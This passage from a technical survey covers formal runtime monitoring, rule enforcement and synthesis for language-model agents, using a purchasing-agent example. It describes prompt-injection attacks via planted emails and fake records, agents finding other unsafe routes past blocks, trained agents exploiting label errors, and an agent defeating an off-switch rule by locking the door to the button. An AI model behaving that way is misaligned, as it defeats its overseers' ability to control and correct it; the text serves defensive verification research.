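Several language-model agents produced the logs, and the judges decided whether each action broke a rule. Some judges received only the rules, some also received examples of each rule being kept and broken, and some also received a list of the propositions that were true at each step. In TRAC, a language model supplied the labels and the monitor used them to check the rules. The score was F1, which combines the share of flagged violations that are real with the share of real violations that are flagged.

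TRAC had the highest F1 in all three environments. Even with small models supplying its labels, it did better than the largest models acting as judges. Giving the judges the correct propositions did not reliably improve their scores, which suggests that they had trouble with the order of events as well as with recognising them.

Some features of the comparison favour TRAC. The correct answers came from running TRAC with perfect labels, so it could only make labelling errors. It also started from correct formulas, which the researchers wrote by hand for two of the environments, while the judges worked from English. A company that starts from an English policy could also get the formula wrong. The models tested date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may judge better.

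In a second experiment, which removed the labelling problem, Alamdari and colleagues generated traces of random events such as "Observed a red oval (number 19) alongside a deer" and asked models whether a complete trace satisfied a rule. Half of the traces did, so guessing would be 50% accurate. The simple rule was F(*A* ∧ X F *B*), meaning that *A* occurs and *B* occurs later. The complex rule allowed 16 sequences of events. The models could not use tools.

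Accuracy fell in three ways:

- **Distance.** On the simple rule, smaller models began to fail when about 10 steps separated *A* from *B*, and with longer gaps they dropped almost to guessing. The largest models stayed accurate on this rule but declined on the complex one as the gaps grew towards 1,000 steps.
- **Number of rules.** Accuracy fell as the number of rules to check at once rose from 1 to 20.
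- **Number of facts per step.** Accuracy also fell when each step described more things, most of them irrelevant to the rule.

More precise English did not reliably help, even with the LTL formula added. A monitor avoids these weaknesses because it stores only the remaining formula, however long ago the payment was. A model allowed to run code could write such a monitor itself.

### Predicting a violation

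Alamdari and colleagues extended TRAC so that it could act before a violation. At each step, the program has the agent's model write several possible continuations and counts how many break a rule within the next three steps. If 2 of 10 continuations contain an unapproved payment, the estimated risk is 0.2. When the risk reaches a threshold, the program intervenes in one of these ways:

- It generates five candidate actions and picks the one with the fewest predicted violations.
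- It adds the remaining formula, in English, to the agent's prompt and tells the agent to check that it complies.
- It replaces the action with one from a copy of the model whose only instruction is to follow the rules.

In 40 runs per setting, every combination of model and environment had fewer violations with at least one of these interventions, though the improvement varied in size. The agents' task scores did not drop significantly.

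The forecast can miss violations because the model writes its continuations without seeing how the environment would respond to each action. It also never predicts a violation of the reporting rule, because no single step violates that rule. The knife rule avoids this problem because it has a deadline of four steps.

### Blocking a call before it runs

Prediction requires extra model calls. For a rule about the order of tool calls, a program can instead add the proposed call to the trace and check the formula before carrying the call out. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) describes a language for this purpose. Its formulas can contain variables for values in the trace, such as file names or order numbers. The purchasing agent's rule can then say that for every order *x*, there is no payment for *x* until an approval for *x*. The program checks the rule separately for each order, so it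 handles runs such as *a-a-p-p* correctly, and the rule's author does not have to write a formula for every order.

The program blocks a call only if the call definitely violates a rule. It waits until the run is over to check rules such as "every search is eventually followed by a citation". Each run then gets a compliance score, which is 1 minus the broken rules' share of the total weight. If the approval rule has weight 10 and the reporting rule weight 4, *p-a-r* scores 1 − 10/14 ≈ 0.29 and *a-p* scores 1 − 4/14 ≈ 0.71.

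Elkoussy and Perez tested seven models on 12 kinds of task that required 2 to 50 tool calls in a prescribed order. The tools did simple arithmetic, so a wrong answer pointed to a mistake in the procedure. In one setting, block-and-warn, the program blocked a violating call with a warning but let it through if the agent repeated it. In the other, soft-block, it ended the run after three violations of the same rule. The table gives the average compliance scores.

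| Model | No checks | Block-and-warn | Soft-block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.617 | 0.717 | 0.623 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.789 | 0.961 | 0.877 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.874 | 0.829 | 0.799 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.596 | 0.867 | 0.530 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.909 | 0.896 | 0.937 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.735 | 0.823 | 0.739 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.831 | 0.891 | 0.724 |

Warnings raised the scores of five of the seven models and slightly lowered those of two that already did well. Ending the run lowered the scores of three. An agent that has to stop cannot correct its mistakes, and a forced stop can itself break a rule. For example, if the program ends the purchasing agent's run just after a payment, the agent cannot report that payment. Elkoussy and Perez warn that stopping in the middle of a real transaction can do harm.

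Most failures were in the order of tool calls, not the choice of tools. When run without checks, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the right answer in 94% of runs but passed only 15% of the checks on the overall sequence of calls. Testing only the final answers would have missed this. However, the rules came from one reference run per task, so the score may also penalise some harmless changes of order.

Agent-C, the system that Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, present, intervenes while the model is still writing the call. An author writes rules with predicates such as Before and After. For the purchasing agent, a Before rule can require that a payment for an order come after an approval for the same order. When the model has written a complete call, the program does the following:

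1. It looks up any facts that the rules mention, such as who owns an order, in the tools' databases.
2. It translates the rules, the trace so far and the proposed call into formulas of first-order logic.
3. A solver checks whether any continuation of the trace would satisfy all of them. This is the same as asking whether the verdict is something other than violated.
4. If there is no such continuation, the program deletes the call and the model writes another one. With models that run on a provider's servers, the program cannot go back to an earlier point in the text, so it sends the whole prompt again.

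After a fixed number of failed attempts, the program records an error message for the model to read and does not carry out any call.

Kamath and colleagues prove that if a trace complies with the rules, it still complies after any call the system allows. The system allows a payment without a report because a report could still follow. When the agent tries to finish, the program adds an end marker to the trace and checks it again. If the report is missing, the run ends with an error, but the payment remains unreported. *MENTOR* (2026) is stricter. The agent has to call a tool named "done" to finish, and the monitor blocks that call while the task is incomplete and returns advice on what to do first.

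On τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline, Agent-C raised policy compliance from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5, and from 37.8% to 100% on average for open-weight models. The open-weight models reached 82.3% with AgentSpec, which checks hand-written rules for individual actions, and 73.8% with DynaGuard, which uses a language model as judge. Agent-C's 100% is expected from the proof, and it holds only for the rules as the researchers wrote them.

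The share of tasks that agents completed while complying also rose, from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5. The abstract of the conference version of *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* gives lower figures but similar gains, from 66.1% to 69.3% and from 61.0% to 64.3% respectively.

Other evidence on blocking is less encouraging. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing safety requirements for language-model agents. In one, also on τ-bench, a system blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly because they found other unsafe ways to proceed. Dantas and colleagues call this the verifier tax. Agent-C may have avoided it by checking every call against every rule and having the model write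 a replacement immediately, but no study has directly compared the two systems.

The review's main finding is that writing correct specifications is the bottleneck. On one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations from English into PDDL had the correct meaning, which fits the poor results for translation into LTL described earlier. Dantas and colleagues consider runtime monitoring the most mature way to enforce requirements, but they note that its guarantees cover only single steps or short stretches of a run. They also give seven of their nine main claims their lowest certainty rating, because each rests on only one or two studies.

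### The score as a training reward

A compliance score can also be used to train an agent. Elkoussy and Perez fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small model, by reinforcement learning on 300 short tasks. The compliance score made up half of the reward, and the rest depended on the correctness of the answer and how closely the run matched a reference run. The agent receives this reward once, at the end of the run, whereas a reward machine gives rewards during the run. The weights of the rules determine how much each violation lowers the reward.

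On two kinds of task absent from training, correct answers rose from 7.7% to 46.2% and compliance from 0.628 to 0.803. On the full set of harder tasks, correct answers rose from 13.4% to 57.2%, and the average number of tool calls fell from 50.5 to 9.1. The model also improved on tasks whose structure had no counterpart in training, so it did not just memorise sequences of calls. The experiment used only one small model, and it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the compliance score, because the other two parts of the reward also favoured correct runs.

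### Checking logs of attacks

In the studies so far, researchers wrote the rules for a particular set of tasks. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) tested how well a few general rules detect attacks in existing logs from three collections. In AgentDojo, attackers place text in an email or document to divert the agent from its task. STAC contains 483 attacks made up of steps that each look harmless. R-Judge contains 571 records of agents' runs, some safe and some unsafe. The researchers ran no agents, so the study measures detection, not prevention.

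The rules were five versions of the approval rule, each requiring earlier approval for one kind of action: deleting things, switching off protections, committing money, sending data out or operating devices. They flagged 70.1% of the successful AgentDojo attacks on agents using GPT-4o and 71.8% of the STAC attacks, but also 29.3% of the AgentDojo runs without an attack. Because there were only 123 such runs, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be between 22% and 38%.

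The logs contain almost no approvals, which explains the many false alarms. An AgentDojo run has only one user message, at the start, so the user cannot approve a proposed action. If no trace contains *a*, H(*p* → O *a*) is false of every run with a payment, and a list of risky tool names would give the same result. In AgentDojo's banking tasks, where ordinary users also make payments, the rules flagged 97.4% of successful attacks and 79.2% of harmless runs.

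Rules worked better when they relied on facts that the logs do contain. For payments, Kekatos and colleagues replaced the approval with the condition that the payee had appeared earlier in the account's records. On the banking tasks, false alarms from the payment rule fell from 44.0% to 24.0%, while detection fell less, from 79.2% to 70.0%. A similar rule for email recipients lowered false alarms from 15.2% to 10.9% and detection from 42.5% to 39.2%. Such rules depend on reliable records, and an attacker may be able to plant text that looks like a record. Counting a payee as known only if it came from a lookup the agent itself had requested stopped the attacks of this kind that the researchers tried, without reducing detection.

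### What tool calls can and cannot decide

Many rules depend only on which tools the agent called, in what order and with what arguments. "Pay for order 17 only after the approval tool has returned an approval for order 17" is one example. Code can read these facts directly from the log, so labelling errors arise only if the log itself is wrong or incomplete. Other rules depend on what a text means, such as whether the manager's email was an approval or whether the report to accounts is accurate. The error rates differ a great deal:

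| What the labeller has to decide | Method | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Which tool the agent called, with which arguments | Code that reads the call | None if the log is correct |
| What kind of action a tool performs | Keywords in the tool's name | 13% of 54 tool names |
| Whether a text describes a certain action or fact | Language model | 1–2% in ScienceWorld, 1–13% in TextWorld, 21–23% in Trucks |
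| Whether a run is unsafe because of what a text means | General rules about actions | 76% of unsafe runs missed, 16% of safe runs flagged |

The first row follows from how such labels work. The second and fourth rows come from Kekatos and colleagues, and the third comes from Alamdari and colleagues. Kekatos and colleagues took the runs in the fourth row from R-Judge, where most unsafe cases involve things like private information or bad advice. The rows measure different things, so they support only a rough ranking.

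Even the keyword method made mistakes. Kekatos and colleagues' first version treated "ack" as a sign of approval, so it also matched "Slack", the messaging service. Fixing this error and one other raised detection on AgentDojo from 61.6% to 70.1%.

In Trucks, all six labelling models were right between 77% and 79% of the time, whatever their size. The difficulty may therefore lie in the task, perhaps because some rules depend on facts that cannot be determined from a single action, such as whether an area of the truck is free.

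Small error rates add up over a long run. If a labeller is right 99% of the time, with independent errors and one label per step, the chance of at least one wrong label in 100 steps is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Many of these errors would not change the monitor's verdict, but a false approval would.

Code can check some properties of a text without interpreting its meaning. Elkoussy and Perez required every file name, identifier and number in an agent's answer to have appeared earlier in a tool's output. They compared this check with a language model that judged whether the tool outputs supported the answer. The check accepted 20.9% of answers and the language model accepted 6.4%. The two agreed on 77.6% of runs, but they would agree on about 75% by chance because both rejected most answers. An answer can pass the check by using only names from the tool outputs and still say something false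 about them. A refusal also passes, because it contains no names.

Designers can also have the agent record a fact about text as a tool call. Kekatos and colleagues found that users gave explicit permission in their messages before a change to the database in 52.5% of 1,980 recorded τ-bench runs, but none of the 26 tools records an approval. For their own tests, Kamath and colleagues added a tool called "action_confirmed", which puts confirmations in the trace as calls. A monitor can check for that call without any labelling errors, but the agent could record a confirmation that the user never gave. If the manager approved orders through a form that the agent cannot fill in, the monitor would have a record of the approval itself.

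## When the agent cannot observe the facts in the formula

If the manager approves orders by email instead of through a form, the agent sees only an email, which somebody else may have sent. Let *mail* be true at the step when an approval email arrives, and let *a* still mean that the manager approves the purchase. The agent can observe *mail*, *p* and *r*, but not *a*.

### One visible run in two possible worlds

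Suppose the agent receives the email, pays and reports. If the email is genuine, the trace is {*mail*, *a*}, {*p*}, {*r*}, which satisfies the approval rule ¬*p* W *a*. If it is a forgery, the trace is {*mail*}, {*p*}, {*r*}, which violates the rule. The agent sees the same run in both cases. Unlike a bounced payment in FOND planning, a forged email is something the agent may never discover.

A planner that has to guarantee the rule must therefore find actions that satisfy it in both worlds. *On-the-fly LTLf Synthesis under Partial Observability* (Alon, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) uses a definition from De Giacomo and Vardi (2016), which divides the propositions into visible inputs, hidden inputs, and outputs, which a controller sets. A controller meets a formula if, for every sequence of visible inputs, it stops at some step and the formula is then true of the finished trace whatever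 the hidden inputs were. The controller has to choose when to stop from the visible inputs alone, so it cannot stop at different steps in the genuine and forged worlds.

Under this definition, the agent may not pay based on the email. But suppose the company keeps a register of approvals that the agent can read and outsiders cannot change. The table shows how the automaton for the two purchasing rules runs in both worlds.

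| Plan | What happens | State if the email is genuine | State if it is forged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay at once | email arrives | Approved | Unapproved |
| | agent pays | Owing | Violation |
| | agent reports | Approved | Violation |
| Check first | email arrives | Approved | Unapproved |
| | register lists the approval | Approved | ruled out |
| | agent pays | Owing | ruled out |
| | agent reports | Approved | ruled out |

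If the register doesn't list the approval, the agent can rule out the world in which the approval is genuine, and it can ask the manager in person before it pays. The plan therefore has to branch on what the register shows. The planner includes the register check because paying at once fails in one of the worlds, even though no rule requires the check. Asking the manager straight away would also work, so a planner that minimises cost picks whichever option has the lower cost.

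Checking the register helps only because the planner's model links the register to the hidden fact. The specification must include the assumption G(*listed* → O *a*), where *listed* means "the register lists the approval", and require the rule only in worlds where that assumption holds. Without the assumption, *a* could be false whatever the register showed.

### Planning over sets of possibilities

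A belief state, in this setting, is the set of situations the agent cannot rule out. For a trajectory requirement, each situation is a pair of a world state and an automaton state, because the agent may be unsure both about the world and about whether it has already broken a rule. The planner updates the set as follows:

1. It applies the agent's action to every pair in the set, and includes every result that the hidden facts allow.
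2. It removes the pairs that do not fit what the agent then observes.
3. It counts the goal as reached only if every remaining pair satisfies it.

The standard encoding of a nondeterministic automaton, which uses one fluent per automaton state, also tracks a set of states. It accepts a run if at least one state in the set is accepting, whereas when facts are hidden, every state in the set must be accepting.

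The purchasing agent's three fluents give 8 world states, which combine with 4 automaton states to make 32 pairs. A belief state is a set of these pairs, so there are up to 2³², or about 4.3 billion, belief states. Most of them can never occur. For example, owing requires *approved* and *paid* to both be true, and similar constraints leave only 11 possible pairs. The agent also sees its own payments and reports, so it is uncertain only about the email. If it can pay, report, check the register and ask the manager, it can reach 19 belief states after the email arrives, of which 11 contain one pair and 8 contain two.

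### Constructing a controller automatically

LTLf synthesis is the problem of automatically constructing a controller for an LTLf formula, or establishing that none exists. De Giacomo and Vardi proved that it is 2EXPTIME-complete when some inputs are hidden, which puts it among the hardest problems solvable in doubly exponential time. It is also 2EXPTIME-complete when the controller sees every input, so hiding inputs does not change the worst-case complexity class. Hidden inputs do make the problem harder when the specification is already a deterministic automaton. Finding a controller then takes polynomial time if all inputs are visible, but is EXPTIME-complete if some are hidden.

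De Giacomo and Vardi gave two algorithms. One builds the deterministic automaton for the formula, which can be doubly exponential in size, and then forms sets of its states, which can add a third exponential. The other avoids the third exponential by looking for violations:

1. It builds a nondeterministic automaton for the negated formula, which accepts the traces that break the rule. This automaton is at most exponentially larger than the formula.
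2. It deletes the hidden propositions from the transitions. A nondeterministic automaton may guess, so it now accepts a visible trace if some hidden values would make that trace a violation.
3. It makes the automaton deterministic, which can add a second exponential.
4. It swaps accepting and non-accepting states. The result accepts exactly the visible traces that are safe whatever the hidden values were.

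For the approval rule, the automaton from the second step accepts the run of email, payment and report, since it can guess that *a* never occurred. After the swap, it rejects that run.

Tabajara and Vardi (2020), in *LTLf Synthesis under Partial Observability*, implemented both algorithms and found that the one with the worse theoretical bound was often faster. One reason is that determinising and minimising an automaton often shrinks it.

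Alon and colleagues used formula progression, the step-by-step rewriting that monitors such as TRAC perform. When a proposition is hidden, their program rewrites the formula once for each value the proposition could have and joins the results with "and". When the email arrives, ¬*p* W *a* becomes true if *a* is true and stays the same if *a* is false. Joining these results gives ¬*p* W *a*, so the email doesn't change the formula. If the agent pays at the next step, the result for the case where *a* is false is false, so the conjunction is false too.

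Storing a belief state as one formula also keeps the number of distinct belief states at most doubly exponential. On three families of problems written with hidden inputs, the program was on average 28 to 127 times faster than the better of two older tools. The program builds belief states only when the search reaches them, and a version that built them all in advance was 1.2 to 17 times slower, depending on the family.

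Guarding against every possible forgery can leave the agent unable to act, for example if there is no register and the manager is away. Hagemeier, De Giacomo and Vardi (2024), in *LTLf Synthesis Under Unreliable Input*, propose a compromise with two formulas. Every run must satisfy a main formula if the controller's readings are correct, and a weaker backup formula even if they are wrong. In one of their examples, a hiker wants to eat every berry that isn't poisonous. She may misjudge a berry, so the backup formula requires her to be healthy at the end of the trail. She satisfies it by collecting medicinal herbs on the way and taking them after eating. The purchasing agent's backup formula could require that every unapproved payment be refundable. The agent could then pay based on an email, but only to suppliers that give refunds. Synthesis with a backup formula is also 2EXPTIME-complete.

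### Doubts with probabilities

If an office accepts a small risk of forgery, the belief state is a probability distribution over situations. The planning problem then becomes a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which actions have random outcomes and the agent sees only part of the result.

The purchasing agent could reach only 19 sets of possibilities, but there is no limit on the number of probability distributions it could reach. Suppose that 90% of approval emails are genuine, and that the agent can repeat a check that is right 90% of the time, with independent errors. One positive result raises the probability that the email is genuine from 0.9 to about 0.988, and a second raises it to about 0.9986. Each further positive result raises it again, but never to 1. A planner therefore cannot go through every possible belief, as it can with the 19 sets.

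*Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) uses this contrast to explain a 1999 result by Madani and colleagues. They proved that probabilistic planning is undecidable even in its simplest form, where the agent observes nothing, so no program can determine for every such problem whether a good enough plan exists. The program might have to search infinitely many plans. If every run must end within a fixed number of steps, the number of plans is finite and the question becomes decidable, though it can still be very hard.

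For runs that never end, *What is Decidable about Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with ω-Regular Objectives* (2013) covers a class of objectives that includes every LTL formula. Whether some policy satisfies the objective with probability 1 is undecidable in general, but decidable in exponential time if the policy may use only finite memory. Whether some policy satisfies the objective with at least a given probability, such as 99%, is undecidable even then. Tools therefore have to approximate or work with restricted models. *Revelations* (2024) identifies one class of POMDPs for which these objectives are decidable.

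### "Pay only when you know it is approved"

Epistemic logic, the logic of knowledge, adds an operator K. The formula K φ, "the agent knows φ", is true at a step of a run if φ is true at that step in every possible run that has looked the same to the agent so far. The rule "pay only when you know it is approved" is then

G(*p* → K O *a*).

If the agent pays right after the email, at least one run that fits its observations contains no approval. K O *a* is therefore false, and the agent breaks the rule even if the email is genuine. In that case the plain rule G(*p* → O *a*) is true, but only by luck. After the register has listed the approval, every run that fits the agent's observations contains one, so the agent may pay.

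A policy that guarantees the plain rule in every world also obeys the version with K. At each payment, every run the agent cannot tell apart from the real one contains the same payment, and the policy ensures that an approval came before it. An auditor judging a single run may still reach different verdicts under the two versions, because only the version with K counts a payment as a violation when an approval came first but the agent didn't know about it.

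Some goals cannot be expressed without K. For example, an office may want the agent to find out whether the email is genuine, which is written F(K O *a* ∨ K ¬O *a*). Without the two K's, the part in brackets becomes O *a* ∨ ¬O *a*, which is always true, so an agent could satisfy the formula without finding out anything.

Alon and colleagues' construction gives a way to compute K. They prove that their automaton accepts a visible trace exactly when every full trace that matches it satisfies the formula, which is the definition of K φ at the last step. In the purchasing example, a single fluent is enough: *known_approved*, which becomes true when the register lists the approval or the manager approves in person. The update rule for *ok* uses it in place of *once_approved*, so the rule about knowledge becomes an ordinary final-state goal.

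What the agent "knows" in this sense depends on which runs the modeller considers possible. If someone can tamper with the register and the model omits that possibility, K O *a* can be true when nobody has approved anything. The operator also describes what the agent's observations rule out, not whether the agent has drawn the conclusion, which depends on its internal state.

### Goals about what other people know

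The reporting rule is satisfied when the agent sends a report, even if nobody in the accounts department opens it. With an operator K_acc for what the department knows, the office can write the rule it wants as G(*p* → F K_acc O *p*), which requires the department to eventually know about every payment.

Knowledge about knowledge can be nested without limit. Suppose emails sometimes get lost. The manager approves an order by email, and the agent knows the order is approved, but the manager doesn't know that the agent knows. The agent confirms, but now it doesn't know whether the confirmation arrived. Each further message adds a level, and no finite list of fluents covers every level.

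Epistemic planning is the search for plans that lead to such states of knowledge. Thomas Bolander and Mikkel Birkegaard Andersen approach it with dynamic epistemic logic in *Epistemic planning for single- and multi-agent systems*, describing each action by what it changes and who notices. With several agents, the problem is undecidable in general. According to Bolander (2017), in *A Gentle Introduction to Epistemic Planning*, two agents are enough to make it undecidable, even if the actions only pass on information and change no other facts.

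Several restrictions make the problem decidable:

- If the preconditions of actions mention only ordinary facts and never knowledge, a program can decide whether a plan exists. If in addition the actions change only knowledge, the problem is PSPACE-complete, like classical planning.
- Burigana, Felli and colleagues (2023), in *A Semantic Approach to Decidability in Epistemic Planning*, leave the actions alone and add an axiom called commutativity, which limits how far agents can reason about one another's knowledge.
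- Bolander, Burigana and Montali (2024), in *Depth-Bounded Epistemic Planning*, limit the planner to *b* levels of nested knowledge. It finds a plan whenever one exists within that limit, but each additional level adds an exponential to the worst-case running time.

A limit on depth also allows the use of classical planners. RP-MEP, the planner Muise and co-authors present in *Planning Over Multi-Agent Epistemic States* (2015), turns statements about belief into ordinary fluents. "Accounts believes the order is approved" has depth 1, and "the manager believes that accounts believes the order is approved" has depth 2. With three parties, a single fact gives 3 statements of depth 1 and 9 of depth 2, and each further level triples the number. *E-PDDL* (2021) explains that the number of fluents could be infinite without a limit, so whoever writes a problem has to state one.

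*A General Multi-agent Epistemic Planner Based on Higher-order Belief Change* (Huang, Fang and colleagues, 2018) lists weaknesses of the planners that worked this way at the time. These planners produced only linear plans, allowed only public actions, and could not represent a belief that one of two things is true without a belief about which. A planner limited to linear plans could not produce a plan to check the register and then either pay or ask the manager, depending on the result. Huang and colleagues built a planner that branches on observations and accepts arbitrary formulas about belief.

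### Reward machines with uncertain labels

A learning agent with a reward machine faces the same difficulty when its labels may be wrong. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments*, showed that this amounts to a POMDP whose hidden state includes the state of the machine. They compared three ways to estimate the machine's state from unreliable labels:

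- **Naive** treats every label as correct.
- **Independent updating** keeps a probability for each machine state and updates it at every step, as if each label were fresh evidence.
- **Direct prediction** trains a model to estimate the machine's state from the whole history, so that it can learn which pieces of evidence belong together.

Independent updating can give badly wrong probabilities. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, a robot digging for gold believes that a certain spot contains it with probability 0.3. After the robot digs there twice, independent updating raises the probability that it has found gold to 1 − 0.7² = 0.51, but the second dig adds nothing, because the spot either contains gold or doesn't. By the same method, a purchasing agent that gave a doubtful email a 30% chance of being genuine would be 97% sure that it was genuine after reading it ten times. The earlier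 calculation with repeated checks gave correct probabilities only because it assumed that the checks' errors were independent.

The trained agents exploited these mistakes. With independent updating, the robot dug repeatedly at the same spot, and a cleaning agent often stayed in the hall without entering the kitchen while its estimated probability that the chores were done kept rising. With naive labels, a driving agent often reversed through a red light, because its camera faced forwards and the light was out of view. Direct prediction did about as well as an agent with perfect labels in all four environments. However, it needs a model trained for the particular reward machine, and in three of the environments Li and colleagues trained that model on 2,000 runs with correct labels.

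An accurate labeller can still leave a lot of doubt when the thing it detects is rare. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an office coffee machine detector that is right 99% of the time, whether or not a machine is present. Only 2 of the office's 108 squares contain coffee machines, so with false alarms on the other squares, the probability that a reported machine is really there is only about 0.65. The same problem can arise when detecting approvals, which are rare among the emails an office receives.

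Parac and colleagues use such probabilities to learn the reward machine itself. Their program samples possible versions of each recorded run, gives more weight to the more probable ones, and looks for a simple machine that fits them. In their tests, agents with learned machines did about as well as agents with hand-written ones. The method assumes that the agent knows for certain when a run has ended and whether it succeeded.

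*RM-VLM* (Parac and Ardon, 2026) uses a vision-language model, which answers questions about images, to supply the labels. Like independent updating, the method keeps a probability for each machine state, but it also uses measured error rates for each proposition and knowledge of the order in which events can happen. If a drawer has to be unlocked before it can open, a false "drawer open" label while it is locked doesn't advance the machine. In an office, an "approved" label for an order that nobody has submitted could be discounted in the same way. The table gives the success rates on four tasks for a simulated robot arm.

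| Task | Naive | Independent updating | Parac and Ardon's method | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the drawer and the window | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Close and lock both | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| Put the cube in the drawer | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Put the cube in the drawer and open the window | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Independent updating did no better than naive labelling on any of these tasks, so the improvement came from the added knowledge, not from using probabilities as such. In two simpler environments, where the model's labels were reliable, all three methods did about equally well. When Parac and Ardon randomly flipped 2% of the labels in one of these simpler environments, their method had a success rate of 0.79 on a task with ordering constraints, compared with 0.55 for naive labelling.

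Experts wrote the reward machines used for these results. In a separate test, a language model wrote a machine equivalent to the experts' in 114 of 120 attempts. The method also needs some runs with correct labels to measure the error rates. It performed far worse than correct labels on only one of the four tasks, closing and locking. That was also the only task that required the model to recognise a closed drawer and window, which it did least reliably.

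## Requirements that compare several trajectories

Some rules can't be checked on a single trace, even if every label is correct, because they concern how one run relates to another. Suppose the office also sells goods, and an agent decides which customers may pay later by invoice. Its decision must not depend on the customer's nationality. If the agent refuses a foreign customer, the log of that run doesn't show whether the agent broke the rule, because that depends on what it would have decided if the same customer had been a citizen of the home country.

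### Why no formula over single traces is enough

Let *abroad* be true when an application comes from a foreign customer and *grant* when the agent accepts it. Take one application and vary only the nationality and the decision. This gives four possible traces:

| Customer | Agent accepts | Agent refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Home | { }, {*grant*} | { }, { } |
| Abroad | {*abroad*}, {*grant*} | {*abroad*}, { } |

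A lenient agent accepts this application from everyone, a strict agent refuses it from everyone, and a biased agent accepts it from home customers and refuses it from foreign ones. The first two obey the rule and the third breaks it.

Suppose a formula were true of all of an agent's traces exactly when the agent obeys the rule. The lenient agent obeys, so the formula must be true of both traces in the "accepts" column. The strict agent also obeys, so the formula must be true of both traces in the "refuses" column. The formula is then true of all four traces, including the two that the biased agent produces, so the biased agent passes. But the biased agent breaks the rule, so no such formula can exist. The proof uses nothing specific to LTLf, so it applies to any test that checks each trace separately.

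*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gives the general definitions. A trace property is a set of traces, and a system satisfies it if all the system's traces belong to the set. A hyperproperty is a set of sets of traces, and a system satisfies it if the system's whole set of traces is one of those sets. The nationality rule is a hyperproperty that contains the lenient agent's pair of traces and the strict agent's pair but not the biased agent's. No trace property can make this distinction, because if several systems satisfy a trace property, so does any system whose traces all come from theirs.

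Clarkson and Schneider's examples come mainly from computer security. Noninterference, which dates from 1982, requires that the commands of users with a high security clearance have no effect on what users with a low clearance see. Another example is a limit on the average response time over all runs. One slow run may be acceptable if the others are fast, so checking each run separately is not enough. The same is true of the requirement that at most one run in a thousand include an unapproved payment.

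### Formulas with several traces

Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2014), in *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties*, introduced HyperLTL, which adds quantifiers over traces to LTL. A formula begins with "for all traces" (∀) or "there is a trace" (∃), once for each trace it compares. An LTL formula follows, in which every proposition carries the number of the trace it refers to. Let *file* stand for everything the customer submits apart from nationality. The rule is then

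∀t₁ ∀t₂: G(*file*₁ = *file*₂) → G(*grant*₁ ↔ *grant*₂).

The formula requires any two runs with the same file to have the same decision. The biased agent violates it, since its two runs have the same file but different decisions. The formula doesn't mention nationality, because it forbids the decision from depending on anything outside the file.

The effect of the requirement therefore depends on what *file* includes. If it includes the customer's address, a home customer and a foreign one almost never have the same file, and the agent can use the address as a stand-in for nationality. If it excludes the address, the agent is not allowed to take delivery costs into account.

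An agent that asks questions can also get round the formula. Suppose it asks only foreign customers for a bank reference. Their replies become part of the file, so the two files differ, and the formula no longer restricts the decision. Finkbeiner and Hahn (2016), in *Deciding Hyperproperties*, give a slightly stronger version of this kind of rule. With *out* for everything the agent does that the customer can see, it becomes

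∀t₁ ∀t₂: (*out*₁ = *out*₂) W (*file*₁ ≠ *file*₂).

Here the agent must treat the two customers alike until their files differ, so asking only one of them for a reference before then breaks the rule.

Finkbeiner's *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* describes a version of HyperLTL for finite traces in which the comparison stops at the end of the shorter trace. An agent that drops foreign applications without answering them would pass, because those runs end before the step at which the decisions would differ. A separate single-trace rule that every application must receive an answer closes this gap.

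Other rules allow some information to pass but not the rest. The purchasing agent may know its budget limit, which the office may want to keep from suppliers, but refusing an offer reveals something about the limit. Clarkson and colleagues handle a similar case, a password checker that has to reveal whether a password is correct, by adding the permitted information to the condition. For the purchasing agent, if the suppliers send the same messages in two runs and the agent accepts the same offers, the agent must also send them the same messages, even if the limit differs.

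Auditing requires the opposite, that information does get through. Auditors can detect every unapproved payment only if every run containing one looks different to them from every run without one. The final spreadsheet alone isn't enough, because the agent may have forged it, but the bank's and mail server's own records can be. Zhao, Yin and Li (2022), in *A Unified Framework for Verification of Observational Properties for Partially-Observed Discrete-Event Systems*, express several such properties in HyperLTL, including whether an observer can always detect a fault within a finite delay. The operator K, "the agent knows", also compares a run with all the runs that look the same to the agent.

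### The off switch as a comparison

An agent can satisfy the single-trace rule for the off switch, G(*press* → X *off*), by locking the door to the button. The office wants to know what would have happened in another run, one that was the same until somebody pressed the button. A first attempt in HyperLTL is

∀t₁ ∃t₂: (*same*) U (*press*₂ ∧ X *off*₂),

where *same* means that all propositions have the same values in both runs. For every run there must be another that matches it until somebody presses the button, after which the agent is off.

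This formula is too weak because, if the agent locks the door at step 5, the second run can satisfy it with a press at step 2. HyperLTL quantifies over traces at the start of the run, but the comparison has to start again at every step. Zhao and colleagues discuss the same difficulty for secrets about a system's current state.

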